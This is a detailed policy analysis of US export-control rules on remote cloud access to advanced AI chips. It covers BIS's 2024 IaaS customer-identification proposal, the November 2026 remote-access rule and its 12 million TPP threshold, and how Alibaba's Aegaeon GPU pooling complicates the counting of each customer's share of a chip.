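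Platform as a service (PaaS) fits half of this definition, since the customer controls its applications but not the operating system. BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies including Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, argued that platforms are "predefined" and therefore outside the definition, and asked BIS to say so explicitly. But BIS's own commentary describes the definition as covering every service in which a customer contracts for access to hardware that it doesn't manage. Read literally, that includes PaaS and even finished applications. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that BIS never defined "predefined".

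BIS's proposed definition of IaaS explicitly includes bare-metal servers. The customer rents a whole physical machine and installs its own operating system and programs. Anyone renting a bare-metal server with eight H100s is therefore an IaaS customer under that definition.

On a managed training platform, the customer typically uploads its code and data and chooses a type of machine. The platform starts the machines, runs the job and shuts them down. This could count as IaaS because the customer supplies the training code and BIS expressly included "managed" products, in which the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance. But the customer doesn't control the operating system, and BSA would call this a platform. The case for IaaS is strongest when the customer brings a container with its own code and libraries, and weakest when it uploads only a set of examples and the provider's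 program adjusts an existing model to fit them. If a platform offers both options, the same customer could fall inside the definition for one job and outside it for another.

A serverless function is a short program that the provider starts when a request arrives and stops when it finishes, on servers the customer never sees. BSA listed serverless products among those it considered excluded, but the customer writes the function, so it is hard to call the software predefined. Whether the exclusion applies may also depend on how the function uses a GPU. If the function runs on the GPU, the customer is running its own software on an accelerator. If it sends text to a model that the provider operates, the customer's code runs on an ordinary processor and only the provider's software uses the GPU.

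A hosted database with AI features probably falls outside the definition, because the customer supplies only data and questions, while the provider supplies the database program and any models, such as one that finds records with similar meanings. But many databases also let customers store small programs that run alongside the data, and these could bring a database within the definition, which sets no minimum size for software. The coalition warned that if storing and transmitting a customer's code were enough to meet the definition, email and cloud storage would count too.

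The proposal's definition of an IaaS product is poorly suited to chip controls because it depends on how much of the software the customer controls, not on the chip or the amount of computing. A small web server with no accelerator is an IaaS product, while a model API running on 10,000 H100s probably isn't. The identification rules most likely wouldn't have covered Sichuan University's purchase of 40 million tokens, or even one 100,000 times as large.

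The same line determines who counts as a reseller. A company might rent H100s from a US provider and sell access to a training platform it built on them. The coalition noted that the proposal did not explain when such a combination stops being a resale and becomes a different service. It wanted BIS to exclude companies that use rented capacity to build products other than IaaS. If BIS had agreed, the US provider would have had to identify the platform company, but nobody would have had to identify its customers.

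### Machines on the customer's premises

Many companies run part of a job on their own premises and part in the cloud. A Singaporean firm might own 2,000 accelerators and rent another 2,000 from a US provider when it is busy. Only the rented machines are an IaaS product, and the provider's records cover only those. But the report on AI training concerned the whole model, so the provider would have had to report a run split across both sets of machines if it had reason to know about the part on the firm's own machines.

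A provider can also install its own equipment in a customer's building and manage it over the network. BIS counted an IaaS product as American if a US person owned it or it operated in the United States, so a US provider's rack in Singapore could qualify. But the definition describes a customer who doesn't control most of the hardware, and this customer controls physical access to the rack. Chip controls are clearer here than the proposal was, because sending the rack abroad is an ordinary export.

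In the reverse arrangement, a customer owns its servers and uses a cloud provider's software to manage them. Even if the provider's control panel showed exactly which chips the customer had, the provider would probably have had no obligations to BIS, because it was supplying software, not computing power.

BIS did address one case involving several companies, in which a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on computers housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report it. The building's owner does not, which is sensible because it can't see the job. The example doesn't cover a customer who runs the training itself on machines with two different owners.

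### What providers say they can see

The trade bodies told BIS that their members could not supply much of the information it wanted. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said IaaS providers have no means of monitoring the jobs on their servers, so they can't know when a customer is training an AI model. It said they also lack the staff to judge whether a model meets BIS's technical conditions. The coalition added that resellers often hold the customer's contact and payment details and guard them as a commercial asset.

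BSA made a similar case for larger companies. It wrote that providers limit their own access to customers' data, often by contract, and can't see into a reseller's systems or tell what a customer is using a large amount of computing for. It considered it impractical to record where a customer uses the service, because one customer may connect from dozens of places at once. It also argued that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, forbids providers from giving such records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BSA proposed that customers report their own large training runs and that providers only check that they had done so.

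Both groups represent companies that would have borne the costs. The claim of "no means of monitoring" is too strong. Heim and Egan noted in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023) that Amazon and other providers already detect cryptocurrency mining through the software that runs their virtual machines. But judging what an unfamiliar AI model will be able to do is harder than detecting a forbidden program, and the trade bodies were right that providers would often need the customer's help to do it.

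In a comment on the October 2023 chip rule, written a month before the proposal, Heim and Egan said that providers could do a great deal without looking inside the job. To bill for accelerators, a provider has to know the type of chip and the number of chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), so it can calculate the most computing that a customer could have done. Heim and Egan proposed identity checks only for customers above a high threshold. The provider would warn customers as their total reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks.

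The trade bodies' objections mostly don't weaken this argument, because they were about the purpose and content of a job rather than its size, which a bill records. BSA itself suggested limiting the reports to foreign customers with access to a very large, defined amount of computing, which makes sense only if someone can measure that amount.

Billing records are most useful when a customer rents whole accelerators, which Heim and Egan assumed was usual. A bill for tokens or database queries doesn't list chip-hours, though the provider may have them in its internal logs. To catch customers that split their work among several providers, Heim and Egan suggested that providers use a cryptographic method to compare their lists of heavy users, revealing only the names the lists have in common. A bill also identifies only the payer, who may not be the user. In Datasection's case, the payer was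 a business partner in Tokyo.

### Counting operations before a run begins

The proposal did not say how large a "large AI model" was. It left the technical conditions to later notices, apart from a general definition that mentioned "at least tens of billions of parameters". Executive Order 14110 had used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the whole training run, and BSA, Heim and Egan all favored that figure. Fist pointed out that providers needed something they could measure in advance, which a total is not:

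total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Suppose a foreign customer books 20,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider knows the number of chips, the length of the booking and each chip's peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Running at peak speed throughout, the chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. At a more realistic 40% utilization, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The customer would cross the threshold at about 65% utilization. At 40%, the customer would cross it by extending the booking to about 146 days or by using 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast.

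The booking also doesn't show whether the customer will train one model or several. The customer may not know either, because developers restart failed runs and extend those that are going well. BIS anticipated this with an example in which a deal becomes reportable partway through, when the developer changes the training procedure or discovers that the model is more capable than expected. This is workable for a provider that trains the model for the customer, but one that only rents out the machines might never learn of the change.

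The proposal also covered deals that "could result" in a large model. Taken literally, this would have made the 90-day booking reportable from the start, since the chips could exceed 10²⁶ operations at full speed. But it would also have covered a customer who rented the same chips to answer questions with a finished model.

A provider can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring the equipment:

| Measure | Where the provider finds it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
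|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Order or price list | Peak speed; whether the chip is controlled | How much of that speed the customer uses |
| Chip count | Order and scheduler logs | Computing power available at one time | Chips rented from other providers |
| Chip-hours | Billing system | The most operations the customer could have performed so far | Whether they went into one model or many |
| Interconnect (the network joining the chips) | Design of the cluster | Whether the chips can work together on one large model | Whether the customer uses them that way |

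The interconnect matters because chips training a large model together constantly exchange results and need a fast network across the whole cluster. Separate copies of a finished model, each processing queries on its own small group of chips, hardly need to communicate. Heim and Egan add that customers wanting more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, at least during the shortage of 2023, and that providers often built clusters to a customer's specifications. The provider's salespeople would therefore know about the network before the cluster was running. Once the job starts, patterns of traffic and chip activity can give further clues to its type.

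A provider can use chip-hours to rule out a large training run more reliably than to prove one. At full speed, 10²⁶ 16-bit operations take about 28 million H100-hours, so a customer that has used 5 million cannot have reached the threshold on that provider's machines, even with 8-bit numbers. A customer that has used 80 million may have trained one very large model or served a popular chatbot. Confidential computing, which encrypts a job so that even the provider can't read it, would not change the chip-hour counts, because the provider still has to charge for the chips.

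Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s at 40% utilization and cost at least $350 million at the cloud prices of the time. Few customers could place such an order unnoticed. But the November 2026 rule sets its threshold at roughly 750 H100s, 1/64 of that number, and an order of that size is much easier to overlook or divide. The later rule does have the advantage of counting aggregate TPP, which a provider can calculate from the type and number of chips before the customer runs anything.

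Even a perfect count of operations is a weak indicator of what a model can do. Feldgoise and Dohmen called a computing threshold imperfect but probably the best option. They noted that developers keep finding ways to train with less computing, and that a model may acquire a worrying ability only in its last round of training. They also questioned the focus on training, because criminals had already used Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, for cyberattacks. They advised BIS to go ahead with customer identification but delay the AI reports until US allies had agreed to similar rules.

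### The missing chip and location data

CSET was already skeptical of broader cloud controls in May 2023, when it published a paper with CNAS on whether the United States could stop all Chinese companies from renting controlled chips. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) summarizes the paper's conclusion that such a control did not appear feasible and might have adverse consequences. BIS would have had to rely on its power over US persons, and foreign providers could have avoided the control by keeping Americans off their China sales teams. Export Compliance Daily's *Researchers Caution Against Restricting Chinese Access to Cloud Computing Services* quotes another objection, that the controls would be "ineffective" without chip and location data, which providers did not have to collect.

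The warning about chips no longer applies to rented machines. It never described a technical obstacle, because providers' billing records already contained the chip data even though the law did not require it. The warning still applies to services that sell tokens or database queries, where linking a customer to a chip can require combining several sets of logs, which nobody is obliged to do.

The 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to record where foreign customers were and where they connected from, but it seems never to have taken effect. Such records matter less under the November 2026 rule, because it requires providers to have reliable ownership records more than network addresses.

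In January 2024, CSET (2024) again advised against restricting what US providers could rent to Chinese companies, partly because it thought few of them were likely to want controlled chips from US clouds. Tencent's reported lease of 100,000 chips from Oracle suggests that demand has since grown. CSET also wrote that any such control would rely heavily on providers' know-your-customer checks. Fist pointed out that a customer that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford shell companies and false papers to evade such checks.

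## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

The rule that BIS published on November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, covers shipments of chips, whereas the 2024 proposal dealt with the customers of American cloud providers. Anyone sending controlled chips to a data center abroad now needs a license if they know that the data center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies (those based in, or with an ultimate parent based in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

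BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on publication, but it is an "interim final" rule, so BIS is collecting comments until January 2027 and may still revise it.

### What triggers the license requirement

The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, covers controlled chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It applies to exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Whoever makes the shipment or transfer needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the item is going to a data center that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes the rule as covering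 access "to or for" such a company. The usual license exceptions don't apply, and BIS decides applications case by case.

BIS did not define "remote access", although the phrase is in the rule's title. WilmerHale takes it to mean using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity. That clearly covers a customer who rents whole servers, but it is less clear whether someone who only sends text to a model has "access" to the chips behind it.

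Applying section 744.24 means establishing several facts, and different parties hold the evidence for them.

| Fact | Evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The item is a controlled chip or contains one | Product specifications, purchase records | Chip or server seller; data center operator |
| Restricted companies have access to more than 12 million TPP | Rental contracts, scheduler logs | Data center operator or cloud provider |
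| Two data centers are linked | Network design, software that assigns jobs | The operator of the sites |
| A customer's ultimate parent is in China | Company registers, shareholder records | The customer; others after inquiry |
| A permitted customer trains or supplies models for a restricted company | The customer's own sales contracts | Usually only that customer and its client |
| The use of installed chips has changed | New rental contracts, changes of ownership | Data center operator, if it keeps checking |

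Exporters can sometimes treat a foreign product as outside US rules because its American content is small, but Holland & Knight notes that this exemption is not available under the November 2026 rule. A server maker in Taiwan that knows about the prohibited use therefore can't claim the exemption on the grounds that controlled chips are only a small part of the server.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

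BIS did not specify how many chips the threshold equals. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center crosses the 12,000,000 TPP threshold with its 758th H100. The National Law Review puts the equivalent at 574 AMD MI325Xs, 334 Nvidia B200s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Four GB200 racks of the kind INF Tech uses have about 10.4 million TPP, and a fifth rack takes the total over the threshold.

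This is a small installation by industry standards. Ninety-five servers with eight H100s each draw roughly one megawatt, while the largest AI data centers draw hundreds of megawatts.

The threshold measures computing power at a given time, and its wording sets no minimum period. Access to 800 H100s for one afternoon would therefore exceed it, while access to 700 for a year would not. At 40% utilization, the 700 chips would perform almost 9 × 10²⁴ operations in that year, a little under a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations that the Biden administration used to define a large training run.

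The wording also refers to restricted companies in the plural, which most naturally means that a data center has to add up the access of all of them. If four Chinese firms each rent 200 H100s, they have about 12.7 million TPP between them, although none is close to the threshold alone. Heim and Egan suggested in 2023 that providers check the identity of heavy users only, but a provider that did so here could miss a total made up of small customers. A provider can safely leave some customers unidentified only if their combined access, added to that of the restricted customers it knows about, would stay below the threshold. If customers share chips, the provider also has to decide how much of each chip to count.

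### Linked data centers

An operator could otherwise stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings, so BIS added the term "linked data centers". Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that these are data centers whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links count as well as physical ones. If a Chinese company has 400 H100s in Kuala Lumpur and 400 in Jakarta, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, and the company is over the threshold only if the sites are linked.

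A visitor to either building would have trouble telling whether the two sites are linked. The best evidence is the scheduler. If it can place the same job in either city, the sites are probably linked. A link is more doubtful if the sites share an owner and billing system but have separate job queues. Large clouds fall in between, because a customer can use one account for data centers around the world and copy files between them, but usually chooses a location for each job.

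The definition also leaves a gap when a customer rents from several unrelated providers. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten providers, for a total of 7,500, while staying just under the threshold at each one. This would work well for running separate copies of a finished model, but much less well for training one large model. If the company used its own software to combine the ten sites, BIS might argue that they had become linked, but each provider would see only its own 750 chips.

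### When the customer works for someone else

The words "to or for" mean that the requirement also covers access through intermediaries. In the simplest case, an intermediary rents the machines and lets a Chinese company use them. Tencent reportedly used machines at Datasection this way. The 10,000 B300s that Datasection ordered for Sydney have about 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. For chips on that scale, someone has to find out who logs in as well as who pays.

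BIS went further in the preamble, the explanation printed before the rule. Holland & Knight quotes it as covering a permitted customer that trains "SI models" for a restricted company, participates in such training or supplies such models to a restricted company. SI stands for "super intelligence", the rule's term for AI. In these cases, the restricted company may never use the data center itself.

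Suppose a Singaporean AI developer with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model commissioned by a Chinese bank. The Malaysian operator sees a Singaporean account, payments from Singapore and 1,000 busy chips, but not the developer's contract with the bank. The company that sold the servers needs to know whom the developer works for, but has even less contact with the developer because its own customer is the operator.

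Closer monitoring of the chips would hardly help, because training the same model for a Singaporean bank would take the same number of chip-hours and produce the same network traffic. An operator that inspected the training data might find Chinese documents, but a Singaporean bank could have those too. The operator's best option is to ask the developer who the model is for, write the answer into the rental contract and watch for contradictions, such as a press release from the Chinese bank.

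The clause on supplying models is even harder to apply. Suppose the developer trained its model for general sale and one of its thousand customers is Chinese. Read literally, the preamble covers that sale, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the clause in similarly broad terms. But the computing power supplied to the Chinese customer could be counted as all 1,000 chips used for training, or only the share used to answer its questions. If training ended before the customer appeared, it is debatable whether the training chips should count at all.

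It also matters whether "providing" a model means handing over its weights or includes selling tokens. If only the chips that process a Chinese customer's requests count, the customer would need to buy roughly 4 trillion tokens a month to reach the threshold, under the assumptions used for Sichuan University's purchase. If all the chips used to train the model count, buying a single token might be enough. BIS probably did not intend that result, but the preamble's wording allows it.

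### When a data center does not answer

A server maker can't discover most of these facts on its own, so a note to section 744.24 requires exporters who want to show that they lacked knowledge to obtain information about the data center's own know-your-customer checks and be able to provide it to BIS. The checks must cover whether customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in Macau or an embargoed country. The National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to prevent evasion through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

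If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping, get a license or drop the sale. BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular shipment needs a license.

Because of the words "unable to", a foreign data center that tells its supplier it cannot see what its customers are training may not get its chips, even if that is true. Trade bodies said the same of providers in 2024, when BIS proposed reports on AI training. Datasection's chief executive answered a press question about Tencent with neither a yes nor a no. The same answer to a server maker would now be a red flag.

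The presumption is less useful against a data center that lies. If the data center answers with forged ownership papers, an exporter that checked them sensibly and believed them could argue that it had no knowledge. BIS has also not said how much information is sufficient. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests that a customer's name, a shipping address and a signed statement of intended use may no longer be enough, and that exporters may also need to understand the data center's infrastructure.

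### Chips that are already installed

A data center can change its customers long after a shipment has passed every check, so BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chip stays in the same rack. According to WilmerHale, the operator then needs a license even if it had no part in importing the hardware. For example, an operator that already rents 700 H100s to Chinese companies would need a license before renting them another 58. Sellers that ship without a license must tell the recipient about this requirement.

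To comply, the operator has to keep a running total of restricted customers' access and recheck who owns its customers. A Singaporean customer becomes a restricted company as soon as a Chinese group buys it. The scheduler's logs would show nothing unusual, because the customer's account, machines and jobs wouldn't have changed.

Data centers that were supplying a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to expect that it includes anything above 12 million TPP. A data center that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the consequences are unclear for a data center that applies but doesn't receive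 a license in time.

INF Tech's 32-rack cluster in Jakarta has nearly seven times the threshold, and INF would have to give up 28 racks to get below it. But Indosat installed the racks in 2025, and INF was the intended user from the start. If nothing has changed since November 19, no new shipment or change of use has triggered section 744.24. The 90-day deadline plainly covers Indosat, but WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the license would lift. The clearest threat to Indosat is that it may be unable to buy more chips.

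Indosat's suppliers would need a license for new chips in any case, because the rule separately requires one for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this country requirement if the supplier files monthly reports on the parties, the chips and their TPP.

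BIS also has an argument against the original sale. Since 2023, section 744.23 of the EAR has required a license to export controlled chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. BIS now says the requirement has always covered chips that such a company bought indirectly, and chips in a data center where it was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Indosat bought the racks for INF, which had already signed up. On BIS's reading, the sale probably needed a license in 2025, although lawyers had told The Wall Street Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

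The more-than-half test depends on the data center's total capacity. If Indosat had another 40 identical racks there for other customers, INF would have 32 of 72 racks, or 44%, and would no longer be the primary user, even though it would have as many chips as before. An investigator applying section 744.23 therefore needs to know the total capacity of the data center, while one applying section 744.24 needs to know only the capacity available to restricted companies.

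### Which data centers and which customers

Law firms describe where section 744.24 applies differently. A&O Shearman writes of data centers "in any jurisdiction", while Greenberg Traurig and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) refer to data centers outside the United States. The text favors the narrower description. As the National Law Review explains, the section restricts exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, none of which has happened to a chip that stays in an American data center. The note on customer checks also refers to a "foreign data center".

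Whether the rule applies can depend as much on the chips' location as on their type, but the operator's nationality does not matter. Amazon's data centers in Singapore are covered, but those in Virginia are not. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 B200s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, while renting 334 in Singapore would exceed the threshold. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider in Virginia to identify that customer.

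The firms also differ on who counts as a restricted customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies located in China and companies that Chinese individuals own or control. Most other firms mention only where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, which matches the wording of the license requirement. Jones Day may have combined that requirement with the broader checks in the note.

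The difference could affect a German carmaker whose Shanghai branch uses rented chips. The carmaker is headquartered in Germany, so it isn't a restricted company under the narrower test. The difference could also affect a Singaporean startup whose controlling shareholder is a Chinese individual, since an individual has no headquarters. According to Holland & Knight, the note appears to stretch "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. A cautious exporter would ask about both until BIS clarifies this.

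### From counting shipments to asking about users

BIS had tried other approaches first. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) tightened controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of certain AI models. This "AI Diffusion Rule" sorted countries into tiers and required licenses worldwide, with exceptions. One exception let exporters send a single recipient chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The 2026 threshold is less than half as large, but it applies to restricted companies' access to chips rather than to chips shipped to a single recipient.

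In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In guidance that month, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. Power use is relatively easy to check, but it doesn't show who rents the machines, and a data center a tenth of that size could exceed the new threshold. In a separate policy statement, BIS warned that supplying chips to a rental company could require a license if the chips would be used to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries such as China, but it did not set a general limit on rentals.

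BIS began requiring applicants to list remote users with its January 2026 rule on exporting H200s to China. The list had to include users whose ultimate parent was in one of the eight named places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The November rule requires a similar inquiry for data centers worldwide.

BIS also confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026, that the existing license requirement applies to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese group therefore couldn't avoid the requirement by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. Whether it could rent the chips from an unrelated Singaporean company remained in dispute until November.

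### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its controls on hardware. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS cites the danger that remote computing power could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances. A Chinese company can run the same calculations on a chip in Jakarta as on one in Shanghai, so a control that covers only chips in Shanghai is easy to avoid.

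BIS also has a legal argument. The EAR have long restricted what people may do with an exported item, and they define a transfer within a country to include a change in the item's end use. On this view, BIS is attaching a condition to American chips and doesn't need power over computing services as such, because the operator can offer any service it likes on hardware outside the EAR.

WilmerHale doubts that this is enough. The new rule seems to require a license for the same service that BIS's 2009 opinion placed outside the EAR. WilmerHale also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote access through cloud services. BIS lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

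The objection is weaker against the seller's duties than against the operator's. A company that ships servers to Malaysia is plainly exporting or reexporting them, and asking about their intended use is a familiar part of export control. But an operator that replaces a Malaysian customer with a Chinese one doesn't move anything or give anyone possession of a chip. BIS can call this a change of end use, but the operator can reply that it is still using the chips to rent out computing power.

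BIS's claim that some rentals have needed a license since 2023 is harder to defend. In October 2023, when BIS issued the rule containing the words "for an entity", it asked the public how it should address infrastructure as a service, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). BIS could answer that it was asking about rentals in general, while its reading covers only customers with more than half of a data center. But the rule didn't mention that test, and a company reading it in 2023 would have had no obvious way to know about it. Even John Moolenaar, who supports the new rule, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it closes "loopholes" China had exploited for years, a word that normally refers to something the law had failed to prohibit.

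BIS said in its announcement that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say this about their own regulations, and WilmerHale reads it as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. If a court rejected only BIS's position that taking on a new rental customer counts as a transfer, exporters would still need licenses for chips going to data centers they knew served restricted companies, but an operator could take on those companies as customers after the chips arrived.

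## Alibaba's shared GPU pool: counting the share of a chip that a customer uses

If customers share chips, an operator applying the November 2026 threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP has to decide how much of each chip to count for each customer. In 2025, Peking University and the Chinese group Alibaba published a detailed account of such a pool, in which a GPU can switch between customers' models every few seconds. Nobody has alleged that the pool breaks any rule.

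### How customers share an accelerator

Counting is simplest when customers don't share a chip. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can give one virtual machine exclusive control of a whole accelerator. The customer installs the chip maker's driver and uses the chip as if it were in their own computer. Nobody else can use it until the booking ends, so it makes sense to count an H100's full 15,832 TPP even when the customer leaves it idle.

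An operator can also split a chip into fixed partitions. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU, a feature of the A100 and H100, divides one chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own processing units and memory. A customer with one part can't use idle capacity in another customer's part. If the operator counts each part as a seventh of an H100, or about 2,260 TPP, a customer would need 5,306 of them to exceed the threshold. The chip's classification still depends on the whole chip, even when the operator splits it.

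With time-sharing, the chip runs one program for a few milliseconds and then switches to the next. Each program has the chip to itself during its turn, but its share over a minute depends on how many others are waiting. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service lets several programs run at the same time. A chip may also be divided for reasons unrelated to customers. *AgentServe* (2026), for example, describes a system that reserves some of a GPU's processing units for writing answers, so that long prompts don't delay those answers.

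A model API usually shares chips by batching many customers' requests through one loaded copy of a model. At each step, the chip reads the weights from memory once and uses them to produce a token for every request in the batch. Any division of the chip among these customers is partly an accounting choice. If 32 customers have one request each, the operator can assign each 1/32 of the chip, but the chip reads the weights whether there are 31 requests or 32, so the last one adds much less than 1/32 of the work. Requests also differ in size, since a long prompt takes more arithmetic and a long conversation takes more memory.

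### Models that hardly anyone uses

A GPU can batch requests only if they are for the same model. This is a problem for Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, which sells access to thousands of models, because most of them get very little traffic. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 167.6 million requests to 779 models on about 30,000 GPUs. The least popular 94.1% of the models received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of the GPUs. The sample covers one hour, according to slides by Xiang and colleagues, so each of those roughly 5,300 GPUs averaged about one request every eight seconds. A GPU running a single popular model can handle several requests per second.

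Loading several models onto each GPU helps only a little, because the memory fills up. The weights of Alibaba's models average 25.1 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte GPU has room for two or three. A provider can instead keep the weights in the server's main memory, load a model when a request arrives and replace it when the answer is finished. The weakness of this method is that answers take a long time. If M models each receive λ requests per second at random times, and each answer takes T seconds, the average number of models with a request in progress is:

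active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

When 100 models each receive one request every 27 seconds (λ = 0.037) and each answer takes 16.79 seconds, 46 or 47 models are active at any moment. The 100 models together receive only 3.7 requests per second, but they need about 47 GPUs if each GPU has to finish one model's answers before it loads another.

### Switching models in the middle of an answer

Aegaeon, the system that Xiang and colleagues built, switches a GPU between models before their answers are finished. This works because a GPU can generate text faster than customers need to receive it. In one example, three models share a GPU. Each model produces a token every 25 milliseconds while it runs, but customers need one only every 100 milliseconds. The GPU runs one model for three seconds and produces 120 tokens for each request, enough for 12 seconds of steady output. That leaves nine seconds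 to run the other two models for three seconds each, with three seconds in total for switching. A buffer releases the tokens at an even pace, so customers don't notice the interruption.

To switch models, the GPU copies the intermediate results for its unfinished answers (the KV cache) into main memory, then loads the next model's weights and KV cache. Starting the serving software for a model with 13 billion parameters could originally take 26.9 seconds. Aegaeon leaves most of that software running and replaces only the parts specific to each model. If there is enough memory, it also loads the next model while the current one is working. In tests, about half of the switches took almost no time and the rest took less than a second.

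Aegaeon also uses separate GPUs for reading prompts and for writing answers. In a test with 16 Nvidia H800s, ten GPUs wrote answers for up to 70 models, which the paper describes as seven models per GPU. The ratio falls to 4.4 if the count also includes the six GPUs that read the prompts.

### From 1,192 GPUs to 213

Alibaba Cloud (2025) says that it has deployed Aegaeon's core technologies in Model Studio. In a production trial, Aegaeon cut the number of GPUs needed for 47 models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. The GPUs were Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The 82% figure applies only to those 47 models, out of thousands, and not to Alibaba's whole fleet.

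The trial also had much more hardware per model than the laboratory test. Of the 47 models, 28 fit on one GPU each and 19 need four, so one copy of each takes 104 GPUs. The original 1,192 GPUs had room for about eleven copies of each model, and the 213 have room for about two. Much of the saving therefore probably came from pooling spare capacity that had been reserved for each model separately. Other companies are interested in similar savings. *Prism*, by Yu, Qiao and colleagues, including staff of ByteDance and Alibaba Cloud, describes another way to serve many models on shared GPUs.

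Xiang and colleagues also report GPU utilization, which normally means the share of time a chip is busy. Before the change, it averaged 13.3% on the GPUs with the least traffic and 33.9% on those with the most. Afterward it averaged 48.1%. The original 1,192 GPUs therefore used at least as much chip time as about 159 GPUs that were always busy, and the 213 GPUs used afterward needed only as much as about 102. If traffic was similar, the same requests took at least a third less chip time, perhaps because the pool ran them in larger batches. A customer's measured use of a chip can therefore fall when the provider reorganizes its machines, even if the customer sends just as many requests.

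### Which chip ran this customer's job

Customers of a pool like this don't have dedicated chips. When a request arrives, Aegaeon assigns one group of GPUs to process the prompt and then another to generate the answer. A model with 72 billion parameters needs four GPUs for each stage, so at least eight contribute to one answer, and all of them may be running other models a few seconds later.

After a job finishes, other customers' data soon overwrites the GPUs' memory, so an investigator can't tell from the hardware which chips ran it. The customer's bill lists a model and a number of tokens. To identify the chips, the investigator would have to combine a record of the account that sent the request, the scheduler's log of which groups of GPUs handled it and when, and an inventory of the chips in each group.

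The operator may not keep the scheduler's log for long. Aegaeon's servers share information about requests through an in-memory data store, such as Redis. Xiang and colleagues say this is for spreading the load and recovering from failures. Neither purpose requires keeping the information once an answer is complete. If the operator deletes it and has no other copy, the record of which chip served which customer is lost.

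Storage costs are no reason to delete the log. Each entry could fit an account number, a model, the groups of GPUs, the times and the token counts into 200 bytes. At 167.6 million requests an hour, the entries would take up about 290 terabytes a year, which is very little for a company with 30,000 GPUs. They could leave out prompts and answers, but would still reveal when each customer was active.

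Alibaba runs both the model service and the scheduler, so it can keep all of these records itself. The records are harder to gather if a separate company rents whole servers and runs its own pool on them. The server owner then sees one customer with exclusive use of the chips, and only the pool company knows whose requests ran on them. An investigator would need the pool company's logs and the server owner's inventory for the same period.

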